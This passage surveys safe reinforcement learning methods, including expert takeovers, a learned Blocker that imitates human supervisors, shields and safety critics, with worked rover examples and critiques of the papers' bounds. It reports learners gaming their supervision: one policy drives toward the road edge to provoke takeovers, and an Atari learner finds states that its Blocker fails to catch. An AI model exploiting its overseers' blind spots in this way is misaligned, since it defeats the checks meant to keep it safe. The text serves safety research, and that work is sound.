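Even when the assumption holds, the mixed policy can be far more dangerous than the expert. Suppose a human operator supervises the rover. At "near", the operator explores with probability 0.3 and otherwise drives to the dock. At "far", the operator explores by mistake with probability 0.02 and otherwise drives back. Driving carries the same crash risks as under the backup policy. The operator's error rate is 0.007 at "near" and 0.0216 at "far", and a rover that starts at "near" under the operator's control crashes in 1.9% of runs.

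Suppose a learned policy proposes exploring at every step, with η = 0.05. The switch allows this at "near", where the operator often explores, and blocks it at "far". The rover goes back and forth and never docks, as it does under a fixed risk threshold. It crashes within 100 steps with probability 0.67. The operator was safe partly because their runs were short.

### The driving experiments

Peng and colleagues trained EGPO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates new roads, traffic and obstacles. Each collision added 1 to a run's cost. The expert was a neural network that they had trained for much longer than EGPO, with extra penalties for dangerous driving. They trained EGPO on 100 scenes for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. They then tested the learned policy driving alone on 50 scenes not used in training.

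| Driver | Cost per test run | Runs that reached the destination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 1.26 | 86% |
| EGPO | 0.56 | 85% |
| SAC with a limit on expected cost | 2.21 | 65% |
| PPO with a limit on expected cost | 1.03 | 43% |
| Offline learning from the expert's data (CQL) | 0.24 | 72% |
| Copying the expert's actions | 0.13 | 57% |

The policy trained by copying the expert had the lowest cost, but it averaged 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO. During training, the cost under EGPO stayed close to zero and was lower than the expert's own. This training cost measures the learned policy and the expert together, since takeovers hide the learned policy's own failures. When Peng and colleagues used weaker experts, which reached the destination in 60% or 30% of runs, the training cost rose, which is consistent with the theorem.

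A learned policy can also come to depend on the expert. If it earns reward while the expert drives, training encourages it to provoke takeovers. EGPO therefore limits the expected number of interventions by adjusting a penalty during training. Without this limit, the learned policy drove straight towards the edge of the road to make the expert take over, and it never reached the destination when tested alone.

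In a smaller experiment on one map, a human replaced the neural network and took over by pressing a paddle on the steering wheel. After 15,000 steps the learned policy succeeded in 90% of test runs, with a total training cost of about 6. SAC with a cost limit needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%, and its training cost was in the hundreds.

### When the expert misses the moment to step in

EGPO's switch never gets distracted, but a human might. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, give the human two error rates. As before, ε is the probability that the human's own action is unsafe. The new rate, κ, is the probability that the human fails to take over when the learned policy proposes an unsafe action. Their published bound on the discounted total is

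V ≤ (ε + κ + γε²K/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ),

where K now measures how many actions the human tolerates. The last line of the proof contains a slip, since the preceding steps give ε in the final term where the theorem has ε².

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, κ = 0.002 and K = 1, the published formula gives 0.31, but the one that the proof supports gives 10.2. A direct count again gives a tighter bound. At each step, either the human acts and errs, with probability at most ε, or an unsafe action gets past the human, with probability at most κ. The risk per step is therefore at most ε + κ = 0.003, and the discounted total is at most 0.003/0.01 = 0.3.

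Without discounting, the same two rates give a failure probability of at most 1 − 0.997^100 = 0.26 over 100 steps and 0.95 over 1,000 steps. To keep it below 0.01 over 1,000 steps, ε and κ would have to total no more than about 0.00001. These bounds hold even if the learned policy proposes an unsafe action at every step. If it does so in only 1% of steps, missed takeovers add at most 0.01 × κ per step, so the human can miss a much larger share of unsafe proposals late in training, when there are fewer of them, than at the start.

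In the main experiment, a driver with seven years' experience supervised 30,000 steps in MetaDrive, which took about 65 minutes. The driver was in control for 7,759 steps (26%). There were about 30 safety violations during training, compared with about 1,980 for SAC and 15,460 for PPO, both of which had a cost limit and trained for a million steps. The supervised system had about 0.001 violations per step and SAC had 0.002, so most of the advantage over SAC came from needing fewer training steps. A rate of 0.001 is a hundred times too high for the 1,000-step target above.

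The learned policy then reached its destination on its own in 85% of test runs. When the driver had taken over less often but for longer, the policy succeeded in only 40%, although Huang and colleagues tried this version just once. The policy seems to learn more from frequent, short corrections, but they require more of the driver's attention.

### Training a substitute for the human

An earlier project, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), tried to let the human stop watching altogether. For 4.5 hours, a human watched a program learn to play Atari games and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and supervised the rest of training. The program also received a penalty for each blocked action.

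Losing a life does no real harm in an Atari game, so the researchers chose some events to treat as catastrophes:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | none |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | none |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

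Without supervision, the learning programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker for Pong also worked with other learning programs, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The human could easily prevent all three kinds of catastrophe, because a different action at the last moment was enough. The method would be harder to use where the decisive mistake comes hundreds of frames before the damage.

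Road Runner was harder because the learner could score more by dying. Losing a life at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, where more points were available than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. Such positions were absent from the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. It let the actions through, and the death rate rose almost to its level without supervision. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. If deaths were independent at that rate, the chance of at least one in 10,000 frames would still be 63%.

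A low error rate on recorded frames therefore doesn't give an ε or κ that holds later. Those rates have to hold in every state, but the learner keeps changing which states occur and may be rewarded for finding states where the Blocker fails.

Removing the Blocker once the learner had improved was also unsafe, because in Pong a trained learner still attempted catastrophic actions in about 1% of games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze its learning and made its choices deterministic. They concluded that the learner was forgetting the danger because it no longer encountered it.

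Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = (seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed for training).

For Pong, the human has to watch for a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). The time is this short because an untrained learner attempts catastrophes often. Once it has learned to avoid them, it attempts only about one per 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to discover, they estimated at least a year of watching. They suggested, among other things, calling the human back only when the learner is about to enter unfamiliar territory.

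### When a learner can stop asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this idea mathematically. In each of T rounds, the learner receives an input and either chooses an action or asks the expert, whom they call a mentor. Let μ_t be the probability that the action in round t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then the product

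μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

The learner never observes these probabilities. It only learns what the expert would do, and only when it asks. Its regret is the expert's product minus its own, for the same sequence of inputs, and this regret for the whole run has to go to zero as T grows. The usual requirement in learning theory, that the average loss per round goes to zero, would allow any number of catastrophes as long as they became rare.

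The learner needs a way to apply the expert's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the expert's action is right for one input, using it for another input a distance r away lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × r. The learner doesn't need to know the constant L.

Even so, a learner whose requests for help become rare has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, meaning that in some situations the expert is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In one such situation, the inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into many equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The other action is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle of the section and falling to zero at the edges. The expert's answer in one section therefore doesn't help the learner in the next.

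Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner asks for help 1,000 times. It gets no answer in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess has a 0.000025 chance of causing catastrophe on average. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is around e^(−11), or 0.00001.

This construction depends on an expert whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. The result reverses if the expert's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn and that the learner knows in advance. Either of two conditions is enough:

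- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. In addition, the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform draw.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the inputs can force on the best learner. The inputs can then be arbitrary.

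For example, the class of rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can keep choosing distances close to the unknown threshold.

The algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low by weighting the policies in a finite approximation of the class and lowering the weights of those that disagree with the expert's answers. It queries the expert in a small, random share of rounds to keep the weights up to date. It also queries the expert whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the expert chose the action the algorithm is about to take. This distance rule keeps the regret from each mistake small. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes that each add about 0.0001 to the regret, for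 a total of 0.01.

For n-dimensional inputs, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The share of rounds with a request therefore goes to zero, but very slowly when n is large.

This guarantee is relative to the expert. If the expert survives a run with probability 0.9 and the regret is 0.01, the learner survives with probability 0.89. The guarantee also compares the two on the same inputs, so a learner that has entered a dangerous area is compared with an expert who starts there.

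### Extending the result to irreversible dynamics

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this last weakness. The expert and the learner each run from the same start in a Markov decision process, where actions affect later states and some states can never be left. There are no resets, the number of states can be infinite, and the learner also has to earn reward.

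The learner can't solve this problem without help. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no information about which is which, and it can't undo its choice.

The proof builds the algorithm in stages. It starts with a standard learner that sees the correct action after every round, then limits that feedback to randomly chosen rounds. Next it adds the rule about asking in unfamiliar states, which makes the total excess risk go to zero. The final stage keeps the same algorithm and shows that the loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the excess risk, so the average loss per step also goes to zero.

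The learner never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and a single run satisfies the bound for every definition of "catastrophe" that meets the similarity assumption. We can define a catastrophe as failing to reach any chosen set of states that the expert would have reached. If the excess risk is small for every such set, the learner must visit states with nearly the same probabilities as the expert, and so earn nearly the same reward.

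The argument also bounds the failure probability. Let μ be the probability of avoiding failure if the system takes an action and then follows the expert. The excess risk is then the sum of the added risks over the run, with the expert replacing the backup policy. By the performance difference lemma, this sum equals the learner's failure probability minus the expert's. As T grows, the learner becomes no more likely to fail than an expert in control from the start.

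The table shows how both results scale for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Requests, 2024 algorithm | Excess risk, 2024 | Requests, 2025 algorithm | Excess risk, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With ten dimensions, the learner would ask the expert for help in more than half the steps and still have a large excess risk. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good encoding might need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, and approximating the class of policies takes a lot of computation. They suggest that recorded data from the expert could replace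 many of the requests.

### A cautious policy in place of the human

If recorded data or a simulator is available, it can also supply the expert. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), a cautious policy trained in one of these ways stands ready while a second policy learns to do better. The method, SOOPER, fits a model of the dynamics to all the data so far, including an estimate of the model's own uncertainty. At step t, the learned policy's action goes ahead only if

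c + γ^t × Q(s, a) < d.

Here d is the limit on the run's expected discounted cost and c is the discounted cost so far. Q(s, a) is the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, plus a penalty for every step where the model is uncertain. If the sum reaches d, the cautious policy acts instead. Early in training, the penalty raises Q for unfamiliar actions, so the cautious policy often takes over. As data accumulates, the penalty shrinks and more actions keep the sum below d.

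The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. It assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics and costs with known constants, and a model whose uncertainty estimates cover the true dynamics. The cautious policy must also meet the limit under all dynamics that were plausible at the start.

SOOPER deals with unnecessary takeovers differently from EGPO. The learned policy trains in simulated runs that end as soon as the cautious policy would step in, and it receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there. So it gains by staying in control only where it can do better. Wendl and colleagues also bound the total reward lost over all training episodes, compared with the best safe policy. They point out that the earlier method of Wagener and colleagues relies on interventions becoming rare, without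 giving conditions that ensure this. They report that SOOPER was safer and earned more than competing methods on two sets of simulated tasks, with cautious policies trained from recorded data or in simulators. They also tested it on a physical system.

The switching rule can let too much risk build up when the only cost is a single irreversible failure, because it adds up the costs that have occurred rather than the risks taken. A rover that hasn't crashed has a recorded cost of zero. Suppose the limit is 0.10, γ is 0.99, the model is exact and the rover's backup policy serves as the cautious policy. The rule then allows every trip, as a fixed risk threshold does. If the rover keeps making one-step trips, its discounted failure probability is about 0.50, five times the limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rover doesn't satisfy its assumptions about noise and smoothness.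 But it shows that the rule alone doesn't cap the risk of a one-off failure, whereas a budget for added risk would.

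## Bounds when the dynamics are unknown

Every risk budget depends on the probability that the backup policy will fail from the next state. Computing it requires the transition probabilities, which are unknown in most applications. A learner can estimate them from its own runs, but it has the least data at the start of training, when it most needs protection. A working shield also blocks dangerous actions, so the learner gathers little evidence of how dangerous they are.

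Recent methods put intervals around the unknown probabilities, fit a statistical model of the dynamics, or learn the risk directly without a model.

### Chance in the world and error in the model

A typical guarantee in this area has the form "with confidence 0.95, the failure probability is at most 0.01". The 0.01 is the risk that remains if the model is correct, because even a well-understood rover sometimes crashes. The other 0.05 is the probability that the data were unrepresentative and the model is wrong. Write p for the risk under a correct model and δ for the probability of a wrong one. A wrong model guarantees nothing, so the bound has to count it as certain failure:

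P(failure) ≤ (1 − δ) · p + δ ≤ p + δ.

In this example the total is 0.0595. Cutting p to 0.001 would lower it only to 0.051, because most of the bound comes from uncertainty about the model.

Suppose 1,000 rovers share one model. If the model is correct, on average at most about ten crash. But there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong for all 1,000 at once, and adding more rovers doesn't average this out.

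Reducing δ usually requires little extra data, as it did for Li and Bastani's simulated recoveries, because the amount required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. However, a learner that keeps updating its model adds another chance of error with each update. If it computes ten models during training, each with confidence 0.95, a union bound guarantees only a 50% chance that all ten are correct. The designer therefore has to divide δ among the updates, much as a risk budget divides the failure probability among the steps.

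### Intervals and the worst case

Suppose the rover's designer knows every probability except c, the chance of crashing on the drive from "far" to "near". The designer knows only that c lies between 0.01 and 0.05, and its true value is still 0.02. The backup policy's failure probability from "far" is c + (1 − c) × 0.01, which lies between 0.0199 and 0.0595 for this range of c. Each trip adds a risk of 0.99 × c.

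With a total allowed risk of 0.10 and 0.01 of it reserved for the final drive to the dock, the number of trips depends on which value the shield assumes:

| Value of c the shield assumes | Trips allowed | Failure probability if c is really 0.02 | Failure probability if c is really 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 (worst case) | 1 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| 0.02 (a correct guess) | 4 | 0.087 | 0.194 |
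| 0.01 (best case) | 9 | 0.175 | 0.376 |

Only the worst-case shield keeps the failure probability below 0.10 for every value in the interval, but it also prevents three of the four trips that the rover could safely have made.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build such intervals from recorded data. They estimate each transition probability from how often the transition occurred, then add a margin on both sides:

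η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ).

N is the number of times the data contain that action in that state, and δ_T is the transition's share of δ. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency can differ from the true probability. Because the shares add up to δ, all the true probabilities lie within their intervals with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the rover, a margin of 0.02 with δ_T = 0.05 requires about 4,600 drives from "far", and the rover would crash in about 92 of them. Halving the margin requires four times as many drives. Hoeffding's inequality needs more drives than necessary here because it doesn't use the fact that crashes are rare. An exact binomial calculation gives an interval of about 0.007 to 0.046 from 250 drives with five crashes. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals are possible and chose Hoeffding's for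 simplicity. Both methods require some recorded crashes before the shield can work.

In their offline setting, the learner has a fixed set of data from an existing "baseline" policy and can't try anything new. For every state and action, the shield computes the worst-case probability of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one, and it removes actions for which this probability is too low. An existing algorithm then improves the policy using the remaining actions, and copies the baseline wherever the data contain too few examples. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases. It also improved average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce. But the shield ignores the risk that a run has already taken, so risk can still add up, as it does for the looping rover.

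*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this by combining intervals with a budget carried in the state. It treats the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from the allowed sets. The budget rules are the same as for known dynamics, except that the average next budget must not exceed the current one even under the adversary's worst choice.

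With a total budget of 0.10, the rover can make one trip and return to "near" with a budget of 0.053. It is then allowed to set out again with probability 0.86. If the true value of c is 0.05, the rover fails with probability exactly 0.10. If the true value is 0.02, the same behaviour fails with probability 0.047.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for all the models in the set. As the data grow and the intervals shrink, the shield approaches the one for the true probabilities. In their experiments, shields that used single estimates instead of sets sometimes broke the safety limit.

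The adversary may choose new probabilities at every visit to a state, even though the real crash probability may be fixed. It may also choose the worst value for each state separately. If the rover's wheels either grip well everywhere or slip everywhere, the shield must still guard against the worst mix of gripping in some states and slipping in others. The intervals also require data from earlier operation or a simulator, collected before the shield is used.

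### Updating the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start without any data. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The agent counts transitions as it learns, and every 1,000 episodes the program turns the counts into intervals for the transition probabilities and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows those whose safety probability is within 0.01 of the best available.

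A worst-case shield of this kind can prevent its own improvement. It blocks untested actions along with dangerous ones, so the agent never tries them and the interval never shrinks. Brorholt and colleagues considered an optimistic shield, which assumes the best case. They also let the agent choose a random action 5% of the time without checking it against the shield. When they applied the shield to these random actions too, the agent settled on the first acceptable route and missed better ones in two of the five test environments. But without that check, the agent takes about five unshielded actions in a 100-step run, and the shield can't bound their risk.

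Of the three methods tested for estimating the probabilities, only Hoeffding-style intervals have a guarantee for finite data. These intervals sometimes remained too wide to be useful, so the default was a method that updates the intervals faster but has a guarantee only in the limit of infinite data.

They repeated each experiment 100 times and used a model checker to compute each final policy's exact probability of an unsafe episode. With the default settings, this probability averaged 8.3% in an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 0% to 4.5% in the other four environments. One of these, "gravity", rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. The final policy there was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 3.9% with the adaptive shield, and 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities. The reward was 8.3 with the adaptive shield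 and 19.9 with the shield computed from the true probabilities, so not knowing the probabilities mainly reduced the reward in this environment.

The aircraft result is above the 5% one might expect from the shield's threshold. The threshold applies separately at each state, and in this task the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule. The worst-case shield was not always the safest. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early, and the shield then kept it on that route because less familiar routes had wider intervals.

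The results also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it might slip, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
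| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.6 | 6.9% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% | 5.1 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 5.1 | 0.0% |

### Simulating recoveries with a Gaussian process

Counting transitions works only if there are few enough states to list. A robot arm or a cart with a pole has continuous positions and speeds, so it almost never visits the same state twice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* extends the simulated check of model predictive shielding to such systems. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function's value at any input, together with a variance. The variance is small near recorded data and grows with distance from them, so a high variance marks predictions that are unreliable.

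The method depends on a probabilistic definition of a recoverable state. Suppose the system takes the learned policy's proposed action and then follows the backup policy, for up to N steps in total. The current state is ε-recoverable if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system stays within the allowed states throughout and enters the terminal safe set. The probability accounts for random disturbances and sensor noise.

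To check a state, the shield:

1. starts with a normal distribution centred on the measured state, with a spread equal to the sensor noise;
2. uses the Gaussian process to predict the distribution one step later, and replaces the result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance;
3. repeats this for N steps and draws an ellipsoid around each prediction, large enough to match the required probability;
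4. allows the learned policy's action if every ellipsoid lies within the allowed states and the last one lies inside the terminal safe set.

The spread of each prediction reflects the randomness of the system and the model's lack of data. Early in training the ellipsoids are large, so few actions pass.

Calculating the ellipsoids directly avoids the many simulations that sampling needs when the permitted risk is small. For a risk of 0.0001 per check and a confidence of 0.99, sampling would need about 46,000 simulated recoveries. On a cart-pole with N = 20, the ellipsoid check took 1.7 seconds, compared with 35.6 seconds for only 5,000 samples.

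The guarantee has two parts. The step-budget theorem limits the failure probability of the run to ε, the sum of the thresholds ε_t for the individual steps. The run must start inside the terminal safe set, where the backup policy has no risk of its own, so the gap in RECREG's version of that theorem doesn't arise. The second part says that a state that passes the check really is ε_t-recoverable, with probability at least 1 − δ, under three assumptions:

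- the dynamics and the backup policy are smooth, so that small changes in the state have limited effects;
- the Gaussian process is well calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its errors stay within a stated multiple of its own uncertainty;
- the true distributions are close enough to normal for their skewness and heavier tails not to matter.

Together they give at most ε + δ. However, the proof does not fully support the theorem as stated, because it treats the ellipsoids one at a time, whereas a recovery is safe only if the system stays inside all of them. Li and Bastani multiplied their error by N + 1 for this reason. With N = 20 and a threshold of 0.0001, the same correction would raise the bound for a 200-step run from 0.02 to 0.42. The true risk is probably far smaller, because a path that leaves one ellipsoid is usually still within the allowed states.

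The assumption of normality is also sometimes doubtful. On one obstacle-avoidance task, the predicted distributions failed a test for normality at 13 of 21 time points. Each test used 5,000 samples, which is too few to show much about events with a probability of one in 10,000.

The experiments compared the method with Banerjee and colleagues' planner, a shield that knows the exact dynamics, and with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which limit expected cost. Each entry gives the average return over five training runs, then the measured probability of staying safe at the end of training.

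| Task | Gaussian process shield | Planner with exact model | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain car | 91.3 / 1.000 | 81.2 / 1.000 | −30.4 / 0.995 | 73.2 / 0.884 |
| Cart-pole, rewarded for speed | 30.7 / 1.000 | 65.1 / 1.000 | 152.0 / 0.980 | 171.0 / 0.811 |
| One obstacle in the way | 22.9 / 1.000 | 20.2 / 1.000 | 15.3 / 0.939 | 34.2 / 0.000 |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 / 1.000 | 11.3 / 1.000 | 8.6 / 0.924 | 33.4 / 0.000 |
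| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 / 1.000 | 1,000 / 1.000 | 1,005 / 0.976 | 624 / 0.000 |

The planner had an easier version of each task, without disturbances or sensor noise. The Gaussian process shield's perfect safety scores apply only to the end of training. Earlier, before the model was well calibrated, the shielded agent violated the safety limits, a case that δ and the calibration assumption leave uncovered.

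The hopping robot earned its 1,000 points for staying upright. Its terminal safe set was so small that the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The researchers estimated this set from 256 simulated runs per candidate instead of proving that the backup policy stays inside it.

The method takes the backup policy and the terminal safe set as given. In the experiments, the researchers computed both from the equations of the simulated system. The backup's design therefore relied on known dynamics, although the part of the shield that predicts recoveries did not.

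### Learned safety critics

A safety critic estimates the failure probability from a state and an action, without predicting the states that follow. It can be a neural network that takes camera images as input, and it needs no list of states or transitions. But a network can be badly wrong about situations that were rare in its training data, and an underestimate allows a dangerous action.

In an early approach, *Conservative Safety Critics* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. The agent rejected any action whose estimate was above a threshold and drew another. They showed that, under their assumptions, the safety constraint holds with high probability during training.

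Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) combine a critic with a risk budget in *PROSH*. Their method, ProSh, includes the remaining budget in the state, as their earlier shield for known dynamics did. A "backup critic" estimates the lowest discounted cost that any policy could achieve after each action, and the backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate. If the learned policy's proposal would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in just enough of the backup action to meet the budget.

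The earlier method let the learned policy choose a budget for every possible next state. ProSh instead uses a fixed rule that gives each next state its estimated minimum plus the same surplus. This simplifies the policy's choices but wastes some of the budget. Ignoring discounting, a rover that starts its first drive home with a budget of 0.10 reaches "near" with 0.080 instead of 0.082, because the crash state receives a share of the surplus that it can't use. The proof that ProSh allows the best safe policy therefore covers only deterministic environments.

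The safety theorem covers random environments too. Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions. If a run starts with a budget x₀ that is at least the critic's estimated minimum, then

expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ).

The budget update at each step subtracts one of the critic's estimates and adds another, and each can be wrong by up to Δ. Summing these errors over the discounted run gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of Δ = 0.001 adds 0.2 to the bound, so a budget of 0.10 guarantees only that the discounted failure probability is at most 0.30. To keep the addition below 0.01, the critic's error must be below 0.00005 everywhere.

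Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the bound holds throughout training, whatever the learned policy does. But an untrained critic can have an error close to 1, which makes the bound useless. Δ is the critic's largest error over all states, including those missing from recorded data, so testing the critic on that data cannot measure it. Using the theorem to bound the failure probability therefore requires a bound on the critic's error.

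An overestimate of the failure probability is safe, however inaccurate, if it passes the averaging test for upper bounds from the first section. *Robust Shielding* needs only estimates of this kind. But the test requires transition probabilities, or at least intervals around them, which a method based only on a critic doesn't have.

The ProSh experiments used six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. The cost limit was 10 in four tasks and 5 in the other two. In the two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training. In two tasks about circling inside a boundary, it stayed below the limit after a short initial period. In the two tasks about reaching a goal among hazards, its average cost was mostly below the limit, but the spread between training runs went above it. PPO-Saute, a method that adds the remaining budget to the state but not to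 the actions, was safe in all six tasks, though it earned very little reward in the last two. These tasks count repeated violations instead of a single irreversible failure, so a cost limit of 10 is a very different requirement from a failure probability of 0.01.

### RECREG's three modes

Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG method can use known probabilities, estimated probabilities or a critic, which makes the guarantees for the three modes easy to compare. With known probabilities, the method computes the backup policy before training starts. In the other two modes, it learns the backup policy alongside the task policy.

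| Mode | How it checks an action | Guarantee during training | Guarantee at convergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | calculates the risk from the known transition probabilities | the limit holds from the first run | the best task policy within the shield's limits |
| Model-based | calculates the risk from counts of observed transitions | the limit holds with high probability, once every action has enough trials in every state | the same policy, and the limit holds |
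| Model-free | reads the risk from a learned critic | none | the same policy, and the limit holds |

The exact mode's guarantee during training holds only with the correction for the backup policy's own risk. The other two modes also assume that any excessive risk shows up within some horizon H. For example, a car that can no longer stop in time will hit the obstacle within a few seconds.

In model-based mode, the check is reliable if the estimated probabilities for each state and action are within ε′/H of the true ones, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). Errors add up over the H steps, so the calculated failure probability is then wrong by at most ε′. To achieve this, the learner needs on the order of

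(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ)

trials of every action in every state, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the rover, with four states, two actions, H = 3, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.8 million trials, leaving out the constant. The requirement includes exploring at "far", which ends in a crash 10% of the time, so the rover would crash about 180,000 times before the guarantee began. Like the interval methods, this mode really needs data from somewhere else.

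The model-free mode must try every action again and again for the critic to converge. Its guarantee that the final policy meets the limit with probability 1 therefore applies only after unlimited training and does not bound the number of failures before then.

RECREG's critic predicts the risk if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. The critic in Recovery RL, an earlier method, predicts the risk of the whole shielded system, including the learned policy's future actions. A poor learned policy then makes even recoverable states look dangerous, and the shield intervenes more than it needs to. RECREG also gives blocked actions a value of zero when training the learned policy, so that the policy stops proposing them.

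On media streaming, for example, the exact mode's return was −21.4, compared with −26.0 for the method that carries the budget in the state. On Pac-Man, the returns were 0.995 and 0.966. In a wider comparison with ten training runs per method, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all environments, and most of the exceptions had many states. These figures come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't show how many failures occurred while the estimates were still poor.

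For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the counts with DreamerV3, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next from images. They tested this version on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. One safety rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Over five training runs, RECREG earned more reward than two other safety methods built on DreamerV3 and kept the rate of violations low. Another rule, about oxygen and enemies, matched good play so closely that even an agent with no safety mechanism rarely broke it. The theorems apply to this version only if the network's predictions are accurate enough, which nobody has established.

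### Bayesian bounds on harm

Interval methods guard equally against every value in the interval. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead use a Bayesian approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The designer lists possible theories of how the world works and gives each a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive. Each theory predicts a probability of harm for a proposed action, and a guardrail must allow or block the action while the true theory is unknown.

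Suppose the true theory is on the list with prior weight W. Updating on misleading data can lower this weight, but rarely by much. The reciprocal of the updated weight never increases on average, so Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that such a quantity ever gets large, implies that the weight ever drops below δ · W with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always has a weight of at least δ · W, and the real probability of harm is never higher than the highest probability predicted by any theory with at least that weight.

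This guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so the designer doesn't have to divide δ among updates. The data don't have to be independent either, which matters because a learner's actions affect what it observes.

In the rover example, suppose there are five theories, which put the chance of crashing on the drive from "far" at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Each starts with a weight of 0.2, and δ = 0.05, so the cut-off is 0.01. At first the shield has to use 0.05 as the crash probability and allows one trip. After 400 recorded drives with eight crashes, the weight of the 0.05 theory has fallen to 0.004, so the shield can drop it. The 0.04 theory has a weight of 0.045, so the shield now uses 0.04 and allows two trips.

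A simpler bound divides the average prediction by δ · W. It is valid because the true theory contributes at least δ · W times its own prediction to the average. In this example the average is about 0.022 and the bound is 2.2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

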